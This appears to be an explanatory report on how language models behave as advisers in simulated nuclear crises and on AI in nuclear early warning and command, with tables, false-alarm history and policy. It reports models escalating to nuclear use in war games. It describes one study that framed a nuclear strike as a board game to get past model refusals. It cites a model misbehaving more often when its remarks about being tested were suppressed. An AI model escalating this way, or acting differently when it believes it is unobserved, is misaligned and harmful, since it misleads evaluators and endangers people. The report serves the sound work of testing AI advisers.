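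### Payne's nuclear games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on those of the Cold War. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, each side forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, which didn't have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attack on cities. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

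No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground. GPT-5.2's behavior changed more than any other model's when games had a deadline. It typically went no further than moving nuclear weapons forward in games without a deadline, and it lost all four of those games against other models. When there was a deadline, it typically went as far as threatening to destroy cities, and it won six of eight games. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

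Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose something slightly less extreme, and a rule meant to imitate accidents raised its move to full nuclear war. The rule sometimes raised nuclear moves by one to three steps.

The study's best-known figure is 95%, which Payne gives as the share of games with tactical nuclear use. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes it as the share with nuclear threats. The figure may be too high for actual use, because Payne counts every game that reached the step for a limited nuclear strike or went above it, and two of the higher steps are only threats against cities. Three times, a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those were three separate games and nobody used one later, the true figure is 17 games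 of 21, or 81%. In some of those 17, the nuclear use could also have been accidental.

The scoring matters more than the exact percentage. After each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. A model would therefore have lost more territory by conceding than by standing still. Threats against cities counted for much less until either side had used a nuclear weapon, and the score did not account for deaths. The models could see which side was gaining territory, but not the numbers assigned to each step.

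Some of the briefings also encouraged escalation. One told both leaders that success "requires decisive nuclear action" before the opponent was ready. The models' escalation is unsurprising in a game like this. GPT-5.2's restraint in the open-ended games is more informative, because it mostly kept holding back even though it lost by doing so.

### One model in three studies

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used a much simpler test. A model advises a country called Alpha on its last move in a contest over a resource. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and launching them always wins. Touchent presented this as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. Each of nine models played every version 30 times.

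*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked eight models for advice in 76 written crises. With no opponent and no score, the models picked from five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies.

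| Test | Task | GPT-5.2's result |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | One last move, no possible retaliation | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a country for up to 12–20 turns | Reached the step for nuclear use, or higher, in all 8 games |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | Did so in 1 game of 6 |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise on a written crisis | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

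The rows measure slightly different things, but that can't account for a range from under 2% to 100%. Any claim that a model "chooses nuclear war" therefore needs to specify the test.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, may have found part of the reason. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute and could describe any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu. The players avoided war, even after League and Dawson gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were used. They ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell whether the goals or the lack of a menu explains the difference from Payne's results.

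Payne's earlier work also suggests that the set-up influences how models behave. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models facing short written crises could negotiate, match the other side or escalate. They escalated once in over 700 decisions.

### Why identical questions get different advice

A language model writes an answer by calculating a probability for each possible next word, and the software then picks one partly at random. If an answer begins with "Warn" instead of "Wait", the rest will usually be consistent with that word. Operators can turn the randomness off, which makes answers almost repeatable. But this hides how close the probabilities were, because a model that assigns 51 percent to a strike and 49 percent to the alternative would then recommend a strike nearly every time.

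Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with randomness set to a common default and the options reordered each time. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

That may not be as bad as it sounds, because a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row only 44% of the time. But such a model would give the same answer at least four times out of five on about 84% of questions, and the tested models did so on 67%. They probably answered some questions consistently and others almost at random, so a staff using them would need to know which kind of question it was asking.

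Consistency does not guarantee restraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers in the simulated crises. It recommended no escalation 58% of the time and nuclear use 1.9% of the time, both the highest rates of any model.

Language models also give inconsistent advice when they answer in free text. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava and colleagues asked five models to write advice on a military crisis in their own words. The answers differed in meaning far more than a change of wording would explain. They varied less when the question concerned a particular incident than when it concerned the whole crisis, probably because there were fewer sensible replies. An officer may therefore get more consistent advice by asking how to answer one radio message than by asking what to do about a neighbouring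 country.

### Wording, language and country

Deadlines and goals arguably should affect a model's advice, but some models also respond to changes that should not affect it. In Touchent's game, when Alpha was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese prompt. No staff officer would expect an instruction to reason in English to matter when the prompt is already in English, but adding one raised the rate to 93%. Five of the nine models launched nearly every time in every language.

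Stronger hints had less effect in the written crises. When Jensen and colleagues also told the models that the country's survival was at stake and a strategic nuclear strike was possible, the share of nuclear answers, mostly threats, rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek's model and by about 4 for two others, including GPT-5.2. The share didn't change significantly for the other five.

The country receiving the advice mattered more. In otherwise identical crises, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be justified, since countries have different doctrines. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), which covered foreign policy more broadly, found that models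 often gave the United States and Britain more escalatory advice than China and Russia. Testers therefore can't assume that a bias found in one set of questions will appear in another.

The newest models have had only informal tests. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians on their own side, when the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when the strike would kill Americans, 13 when it would kill French civilians and 27 when it would kill Chinese civilians. In another scenario, it struck 10 times out of 12 when it played the United States against China, but never when the countries' names were swapped and the text was otherwise the same.

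Fitoussi works alone and used very few scenarios, but a gap between 0 and 27 out of 32 is too large to be chance. The pattern was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and absent in Opus 5.5, so testing one Claude model doesn't show how the others will behave. An adviser like Sonnet 5.5 could mislead a government about its enemy as well as itself. If asked what China would do, it might predict far more restraint than it had just recommended to Washington.

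### Are the games a fair test?

Games reward action, and League and Dawson note that human players also have a strong bias towards it because a game in which nothing happens feels like a waste of time. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, add that models have learned from one-sided texts. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. The doubts that officials express in private rarely reach the training data.

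This explains the escalation but doesn't make it harmless. A model advising a real headquarters would have been trained on the same books, and its users would give it goals and deadlines. If telling a model to win is enough to make it choose nuclear strikes, the people who write its instructions need to know that.

The models may also detect that the crisis is a game. Some of Touchent's launches came from models that refused to discuss a strike outside a game, so a game can make a model look more dangerous than it is. It can also make a model look safer. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often in some cases after researchers suppressed its remarks about being tested. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the consequences were real and still saw escalation, but their models were much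 older and may have been worse at detecting a test.

Armed forces add special instructions, classified documents and links to other software to the chatbots they use, and all of these could change the advice. Jensen and colleagues agree and recommend testing each finished system separately. These differences are a good reason not to reject a military system because of Payne's results, but they aren't evidence that the system is safer.

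People also escalate in war games. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) summarises work by Emery suggesting that abstract, computer-run games produce more nuclear use because they hide the human consequences. If so, the format of the game causes some of the escalation that seems to be the model's fault. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the London think tank RUSI, describes AI simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and stalemate was common. Its author had reached similar conclusions from exercises with people. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios, so their figures can't show whether an AI adviser would be worse than the human adviser it might replace.

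Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models provide data about models and not about people. This seriously limits their use for predicting how Russia's leaders would behave, but the games can still help someone decide whether to install a model as an adviser, since that requires studying the model itself. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, similarly supports using open-ended war games to stress-test AI advisers, but would not let any AI-run game inform policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit.

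### Before approving an AI adviser

Anyone asked to approve an AI adviser should first ask how many times the testers ran each scenario. If a model never launches in 30 runs, as in several of Touchent's results, its true launch rate could still be nearly 10%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1% takes 300 runs without a launch, and even those would cover only one scenario. Testers have little excuse for running so few, because runs are easy to repeat; Jensen and colleagues collected 380,000 answers.

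The testers should then vary each scenario in ways that shouldn't affect the advice, such as swapping the names of countries with the same doctrine, translating the briefing or reordering the options. They should also make changes that should affect it, such as adding a second satellite picture that shows the launchers are farm trailers. A model that always recommended waiting would pass every consistency test but be useless when the launchers were real. The options should include requesting more information, because a model limited to five actions can't otherwise indicate that the evidence is insufficient.

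A human comparison group is expensive, but Lamparth and colleagues showed that it's possible. In the best design, teams of officers would face the same crises, half of the teams with the AI adviser and half without, and the testers would compare their decisions. This would also measure how far officers defer to the adviser. Experts will disagree, so the testers should compare the model with the whole range of their answers. If 48 expert teams split evenly over a blockade and the model's answers do too, that may only reflect how hard the question is.

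Finally, the system should keep every answer it gives, with the exact question, the time and the model version, and mark where the advice changed. Without this record, an officer who favours a strike could keep asking until the model recommends one, and the minister might see only that answer. If the model recommends a strike in 10% of runs, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one such recommendation.

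## AI in nuclear early warning and command

AI is more likely to influence a nuclear launch decision through early warning than through a chatbot's advice. Early warning consists of the sensors, computers and people that detect a missile attack and alert leaders. Computers have done much of this work since the Cold War, and some of their mistakes are well documented.

### From sensor to leader

A ballistic missile's engines burn for only the first few minutes of its flight, and infrared satellites can usually detect the heat within about a minute. Ground radars pick up the missile later, once it rises above their horizon, and measure its path more precisely. Computers turn these signals into tracks and estimate where each missile will land.

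In the United States, officers at a warning centre then contact the sensor sites and report how confident they are that the attack is real. If the threat looks serious, they bring senior commanders and finally the president into a conference call. Only the president can order a nuclear strike, and the order goes out in coded messages to crews in missile silos, submarines and aircraft.

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15. Detection and assessment use up part of that time, and American missiles need a few minutes to leave their silos. By the usual estimate, a president would have six to ten minutes to decide whether to launch them before incoming warheads hit, or less if the attack came from a nearby submarine. The president could also wait, because American submarines at sea would survive and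 could fire days later. But launching on warning is still an option, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

Software already detects and tracks possible launches, while people interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several proposals to add AI. The Defense Innovation Unit plans a program that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and identify connections that analysts might miss. In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. AI could also compare a launch's heat pattern with those of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor.

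Nuclear early warning and command involve quite different jobs. *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) separates deciding about nuclear weapons, which includes assessment and consultation, from directing the forces that carry out the decision. It adds that AI doesn't automatically improve or harm any of these functions. A program that flags a broken radar carries much less risk than one that warns a president that an attack is under way.

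### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American warning centre in Colorado, at Strategic Air Command and at the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training scenario had got into the live warning computer. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Within minutes, officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, learned that they had detected nothing, and ended the alarm. The warning centre later built a separate facility for tests.

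Seven months later, on 3 June 1980, screens again showed incoming missiles. The warning centre tested its data links by constantly sending out messages that reported zero missiles. A chip costing less than a dollar failed and turned some zeros into twos. Bomber crews started their engines. But the number of missiles kept changing, different headquarters saw different totals, and the sensor sites again reported nothing. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

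On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the alarm was false because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. *Delegating Destruction* (Keating, Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) states that he did not pass the warning on, but Petrov later said he telephoned headquarters to report a malfunction.

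On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but its path at first resembled that of a missile launched from an American submarine. Such a missile could have been meant to blind Russian radars before a larger attack. Officers alerted President Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. After several minutes of tracking, the radar crews could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the crews. Some specialists doubt that Russia came close to launching anything.

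Only the 1983 alarm came from a sensor error. In 1979 and 1980 the sensors correctly detected no attack and the error arose later in the system, and in 1995 the radar correctly detected a rocket that its crew did not know about. A more accurate detector would therefore have prevented at most one of the four alarms.

### How often an alarm is real

Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and a sensor detects 99.9% of attacks but gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days. Over a million days there would be about one attack and 1,000 false alarms, so only about 0.1% of alarms would be real.

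If better software cut false alarms tenfold, from 1,000 to 100 for each real attack, about 1% of alarms would be real. Adding a second, independent sensor of the original quality would help far more. It would also detect the real attack, but it would raise a false alarm on only about one of the 1,000 days when the first sensor did. When both sensors raised an alarm, the chance that the attack was real would be about 50%.

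| Chance of an attack that day | Evidence | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | One sensor | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | One sensor with a tenth of the false alarms | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Two independent sensors | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | One sensor | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | One sensor with ten times the false alarms | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Two independent sensors | 99.9% |

A crisis changes the result even if the equipment stays the same. If the chance of an attack rises to one in 1,000 that day, a single alarm has a 50% chance of being real. But crises also bring exercises, decoys and conventional missiles, which may make false alarms more common. If false alarms become ten times as common, the chance that the alarm is real falls to 9%.

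Officials have to estimate the chance of an attack, and fear can distort their estimate. If they put the day's danger at one in 1,000 when it is one in 100,000, they will treat an alarm with a 1% chance of being real as if it had a 50% chance. An AI program that drafts alarming summaries of the crisis could cause this error without affecting the warning sensors. Even a true 50% chance of attack would fall far short of the threshold for launching nuclear weapons if the country could still retaliate after waiting.

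Petrov's reasoning fits the same calculation. Tensions were high in September 1983 because the Soviet Union had just shot down a South Korean airliner, so a single alarm might have had a 50% chance of being real. If 1% of real attacks would begin with only five missiles, but half of false alarms would look like that, the small number would cut the chance from 50% to about 2%. It isn't safe to treat every small launch as a false alarm, though. In 1995, a single rocket was frightening because it might have been the first step in a larger attack.

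The once-in-1,000-days figure also understates how often alarms occur if lesser ones count. A Senate report found that American officers assessed 147 possible threats in the 18 months to June 1980, or about two a week. They dismissed nearly all of them without attracting public attention.

### Two sensors and no practice attacks

The second sensor is so valuable only because its false alarms have different causes from the first's. If one false alarm in ten came from a cause that triggered both sensors, 100 of the 1,000 false alarms would appear on both, and about one more would do so by coincidence. The chance of a real attack when both sensors raised an alarm would then be only 1%, no better than with the tenfold cut in false alarms. If just one false alarm in 100 had a shared cause, the chance would still be only about 8%.

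In 1979, three headquarters saw the same false attack because one computer had sent them all data from a training exercise. Checking with the satellite and radar sites exposed the error because those sites had not received that data. A fusion program of the kind the Pentagon plans could recreate the problem if officers came to rely on its combined picture. Satellite and radar may be independent, but a faulty program that processes data from both could show a false attack that both appear to have detected. Two separate programs might also share errors if their developers trained them on the same simulations.

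The sensor data should therefore also reach officers by a route that bypasses the AI. This costs money and may seem wasteful on the thousands of days when both routes agree. Officers also have to practise using the second route, or the few minutes available will run out while they work out how to use it.

Early-warning software is hard to train and test because no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack. Developers have recordings of many missile tests and space launches, so a program can learn what a missile looks like in flight. But they have to simulate an attack, and a real enemy may act differently. Schwartz and Horowitz note that opaque machine-learning systems may make errors that are less likely in a system with fixed rules, and that the lack of real data makes this problem worse. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes the difference between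 peacetime and crisis data as a key challenge in making such software safe.

To support the claim that a system detects 99.9% of attacks, testers would need to observe about 3,000 real attacks without a miss, which is impossible. False alarms are easier to count, but showing that they occur less than once in 10,000 days would take about 30,000 days without one, or 82 years. Testers can save time by replaying old recordings, but those come from older sensors.

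### Better checks, more information and false confidence

AI could still make warning more reliable. Agahi points out that technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms and that software could recognise a faulty sensor from unusual readings. A program that checked for impossible patterns would have had a good chance of catching the erroneous twos in the missile counts in 1980. Comparing heat patterns might have helped in 1983, since sunlight on a cloud changes differently from the heat of a burning rocket engine.

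The same tools might have made the other two alarms worse. The 1979 data came from a realistic simulation of an attack, so a program trained on simulations would probably have classified it as an attack with high confidence. In 1995, a classifier based on speed and altitude could have correctly classified the rocket as ballistic. A simple search of official messages would have been more useful, because it might have found Norway's letter. A language model could do that search well, provided it showed the officer the letter itself.

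Faster processing could also give leaders more time. If software shortened assessment by two minutes, a president who had six minutes to decide would have eight. As in targeting, the benefit depends on officials using that time for checks, such as contacting a radar site or calling the other government.

Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that AI could also help to cause a nuclear war even if people stay in charge. They worry that it will overwhelm leaders with information and worsen ordinary failures of judgement. In their example, an AI system correctly detects mobile launchers moving, and an anxious official reads this as possible preparation for something worse. More accurate detection wouldn't correct the official's reading. RSIS (2026), a school of international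 studies in Singapore, finds the same difficulty in Chinese exercises around Taiwan, where other governments could see the ships and aircraft but couldn't tell what Beijing intended.

Slovic and Lin cite a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults as evidence that accurate facts aren't enough. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no more American troops killed. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to continuing the war, and when it would kill 2 million, 27.6% did. Slovic and Lin call this psychic numbing, meaning that people's feelings don't keep up as the number of victims grows.

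When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40%. A strike that would kill 100,000 people apparently looked moderate beside one that would kill 2 million. Software that drafts options for a leader could likewise increase support for a nuclear strike by listing a much deadlier one beside it, even if every casualty estimate was correct.

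The experiment is good evidence that people can respond weakly to correct numbers, but much weaker evidence that AI would make this worse, because it did not involve AI and its participants were not leaders with six minutes to decide. The argument about overload is convincing without the experiment. At normal speaking speed, six minutes is enough for about 900 words, so somebody or something has to leave out nearly everything the sensors and analysts have produced. If a summary gives the number of missiles but omits that only one sensor detected them, the president can't tell an alarm with a 0.1% chance of being real from one with a 50% chance.

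A human briefer, like an AI-written warning, can leave out the fact that some sensors haven't detected the attack, but a president can ask her whether radar has confirmed it and hear her hesitate. The most useful item in any AI-written warning would probably be a list of the sensors that should have detected the attack by now but haven't.

### Automated nuclear threats

Some states might automate launch on purpose. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which may still exist in some form. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to officers in a protected bunker, who still had to act. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the system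 fundamentally defensive and note that two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, want the United States to have one.

A leader who knows that a system like Dead Hand will retaliate after an attack has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Dead Hand also had to detect actual nuclear explosions, so the false alarm of 1983 would not have been enough to trigger it. But a country with enough missile submarines has much the same assurance without automation.

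Schwartz and Horowitz worry more that leaders could use automation for blackmail. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction. A computer's decision doesn't depend on that danger unless someone programs it to. A leader who hands over the decision can therefore make the threat more believable and leave the other side to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out the window.

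They tested this with a story set in 2030, in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO responds with missiles or aircraft. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision to launch, and in the other a computer will launch automatically if it detects NATO's response. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat.

Among 800 members of the British public, the automated threat raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12 percentage points and of an accidental launch by 13 points. The share of participants who strongly opposed defying it rose from 11% to 20%. In a second survey of about 1,060 people, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentence saying a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

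The results from 117 British members of Parliament were different. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, yet their support for defying Russia was nine points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less certain of their estimates, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. With so few MPs, the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points.

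These results show why a government might be tempted to build such a system, but not that it would reliably win a crisis. Many participants still wanted to defy the threat, including 42–47% in the first survey. A real government would also have to convince its enemy that the system was on and had no hidden off switch, whereas participants were given that proof in the story. Schwartz and Horowitz advise against building such systems.

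False alarms are the best argument against automatic launch. A computer that launched on every alarm, with an average of one false alarm in 1,000 days, would have a 3% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake in a 30-day crisis and about a 31% chance over a year. Software with a tenth of the false alarms would reduce the 30-day risk to 0.3%, which is still too high to accept for an advantage in bargaining. The system in the story would also react to strike aircraft, which take off far more often in a crisis than missiles are launched.

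### Laws, pledges and reviews

In its defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's order to use nuclear weapons. The policy sets no error rate or test for warning software. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review used broader wording, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. The head of Strategic Command repeated that commitment to Congress in 2025. "Informing" ought to include early warning, but the military could meet the commitment by having one officer read an AI summary aloud.

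In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chatham House suggests extending this pledge to every nuclear-armed state, through separate national statements if a joint one proves too difficult. The pledge is useful because it rules out the automated threat described above. But outsiders would find it very hard to verify, since software inside a command bunker doesn't show up in satellite images.

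Later talks have dealt with AI more broadly. In late September 2026, the United States and China set up the AI dialogue that their officials had discussed days earlier and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The 1995 alarm shows how such channels can fail, since Norway sent its message in good time but nobody passed it on to the radar crew. An unannounced test message would show how long it takes to reach a warning officer on the other side.

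Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen in November, according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then speaking of "major" operations. The difference matters because thousands of strikes in a campaign could each count as minor. The exact commitment isn't clear, since it is known here only from one official's account in a television interview.

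In December 2024, 159 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI in general, and only Russia and North Korea voted against it. A year later, more than 110 states supported a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, but the United States and Russia opposed it. The votes show that the two countries with the largest arsenals don't want the General Assembly to set the rules, but not necessarily that either wants to automate launch. The United States has its own policy against doing so.

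Russia's position is the most worrying among the major powers. Schwartz and Horowitz say that the United States, China, Britain and France have all made some public commitment to human control, but Russia has not. Until January 2025, Russia refused to discuss any measures to reduce nuclear risk, including those on AI, unless the talks also covered Ukraine, according to Asia Research Institute's *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn’t*. Russian officers may well keep people in charge in practice, as officers did in Petrov's time, but Russia has made no promise that other governments can hold it to.

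A country can improve its own safeguards without waiting for an agreement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for regular, independent reviews of how nuclear weapons and related systems could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States carried out such a review in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. The Initiative argues that AI undermines the assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems mostly behave as designed and can be tested adequately. It also warns that AI developers generally don't understand nuclear operations and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

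A good review would start with a list of every AI tool between a sensor and the president, including those in ordinary intelligence work. Reviewers could then feed the 1979 training scenario into an isolated copy of the system and see who stops the false alarm. They could disconnect a radar, or give two sensors the same false signal, and check whether the screen still shows two independent confirmations. Most results would have to stay secret, but a government could publish the date of the review and how many of its recommendations have not yet been carried out.

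### What a human in the loop leaves unprotected

In all four false alarms, the people in the loop prevented disaster because they had separate evidence to check, time to wait for it, or a reason to doubt the warning. A rule that a person must approve a launch provides none of these. It does protect against a computer launching by itself, but AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* considers that scenario a distraction from more likely dangers.

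An officer who sees only the AI's conclusion adds very little protection against false alarms. If she stopped nine in ten of them, the share of real alarms among those she passed on would rise from 0.1% to about 1%. She would have to stop 999 in 1,000 to be as useful as a second independent sensor. Automation bias makes even nine in ten optimistic, particularly after the software has been right for years.

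The rule also doesn't cover decisions that come before a launch. A president could put bombers on alert because of an AI-written report, or approve a conventional strike on a radar that also serves nuclear forces. A human would make either decision, but the other side might still respond by preparing its own weapons.

More time to decide would help with most of these problems. A group of Nobel laureates has asked nuclear-armed states for both stronger human control and longer decision times, according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. The second request is more demanding, because a state may have to give up the option of launching on warning. Military planners object that without this option, a state could lose its land-based missiles in a surprise attack. For a country with submarines at sea, that loss seems much easier to bear than a war started by a faulty chip, but the choice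 is harder for a country without them.

Legislators could ask how often warning crews face an unannounced false alarm in exercises, how many crews pass it on as real, and how long they take to reach by phone a sensor site whose data the AI has not processed. If the call takes four minutes and the president has six minutes to decide, the human in the loop will probably have to rely on what the screen already shows.
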